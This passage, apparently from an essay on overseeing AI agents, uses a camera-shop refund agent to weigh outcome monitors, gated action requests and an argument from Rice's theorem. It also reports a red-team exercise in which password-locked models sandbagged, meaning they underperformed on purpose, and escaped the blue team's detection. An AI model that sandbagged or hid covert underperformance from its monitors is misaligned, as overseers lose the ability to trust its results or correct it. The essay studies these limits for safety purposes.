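For this reason, the shop should keep the stock count even though it comes too late to save any particular camera. The count detects a missing camera whatever the cause, including an empty reply, a brick or a thief in the warehouse. Each discrepancy can lead to a new check at an earlier phase, such as weighing the parcels.

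Outcome monitors work well for harms that are frequent and small, because the shop can tolerate losing a few cameras while it learns. When a disaster happens once in decades, the count is zero almost every year and gives almost no information about the risk. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and may breed complacency. Near misses help, as do people with broad access who are free to look for problems outside the list. Charnock and colleagues hope that wider embedded assessments will find more of these "unknown unknowns". If a harm would be unacceptable even once, preventing it has to depend mostly on the early checks, despite their gaps.

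### Can advanced AI be monitored at all?

A more fundamental objection is that no monitor could be good enough. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at the company Mashin, bases this objection on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Complying with a policy is one such behavior, so McCann concludes that no monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will break the rules.

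The argument rules out a monitor that works perfectly on all possible programs, but nobody needs one. A monitor that catches 90% of bad refunds and raises some false alarms is consistent with the theorem. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses, though he expects each new layer to require more resources and catch less.

Once the agent has ordered a payment, the shop only has to look up whether a scan exists, rather than predict what a program will do. McCann's own proposal relies on this difference. An agent couldn't act directly. It could only submit structured requests, and a single gate would check each one before carrying it out. The scan check works this way if every payment has to pass through it. But a gate enforces its policy even if the policy is wrong, and it can't look up whether a customer's story about a broken camera is true.

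The experimental evidence is more worrying than the theorem. The blue team couldn't reliably tell sandbagging models from those that weren't sandbagging, and OpenAI has said it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. In such cases, the signals now available may give readings too similar to separate failure from normal operation. Better signals may be found, but developers deciding today can't count on them.

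A failure that is hard to detect may still be preventable. In the sandbagging exercise, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but it could still remove it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which the red team had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to.

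If prevention isn't possible either, the remaining option is to limit what the system can do. If the camera shop has no signal before 6 p.m. that separates true stories about broken cameras from invented ones, it can let the agent collect the customer's photos and draft a reply, but leave decisions about money to an employee.
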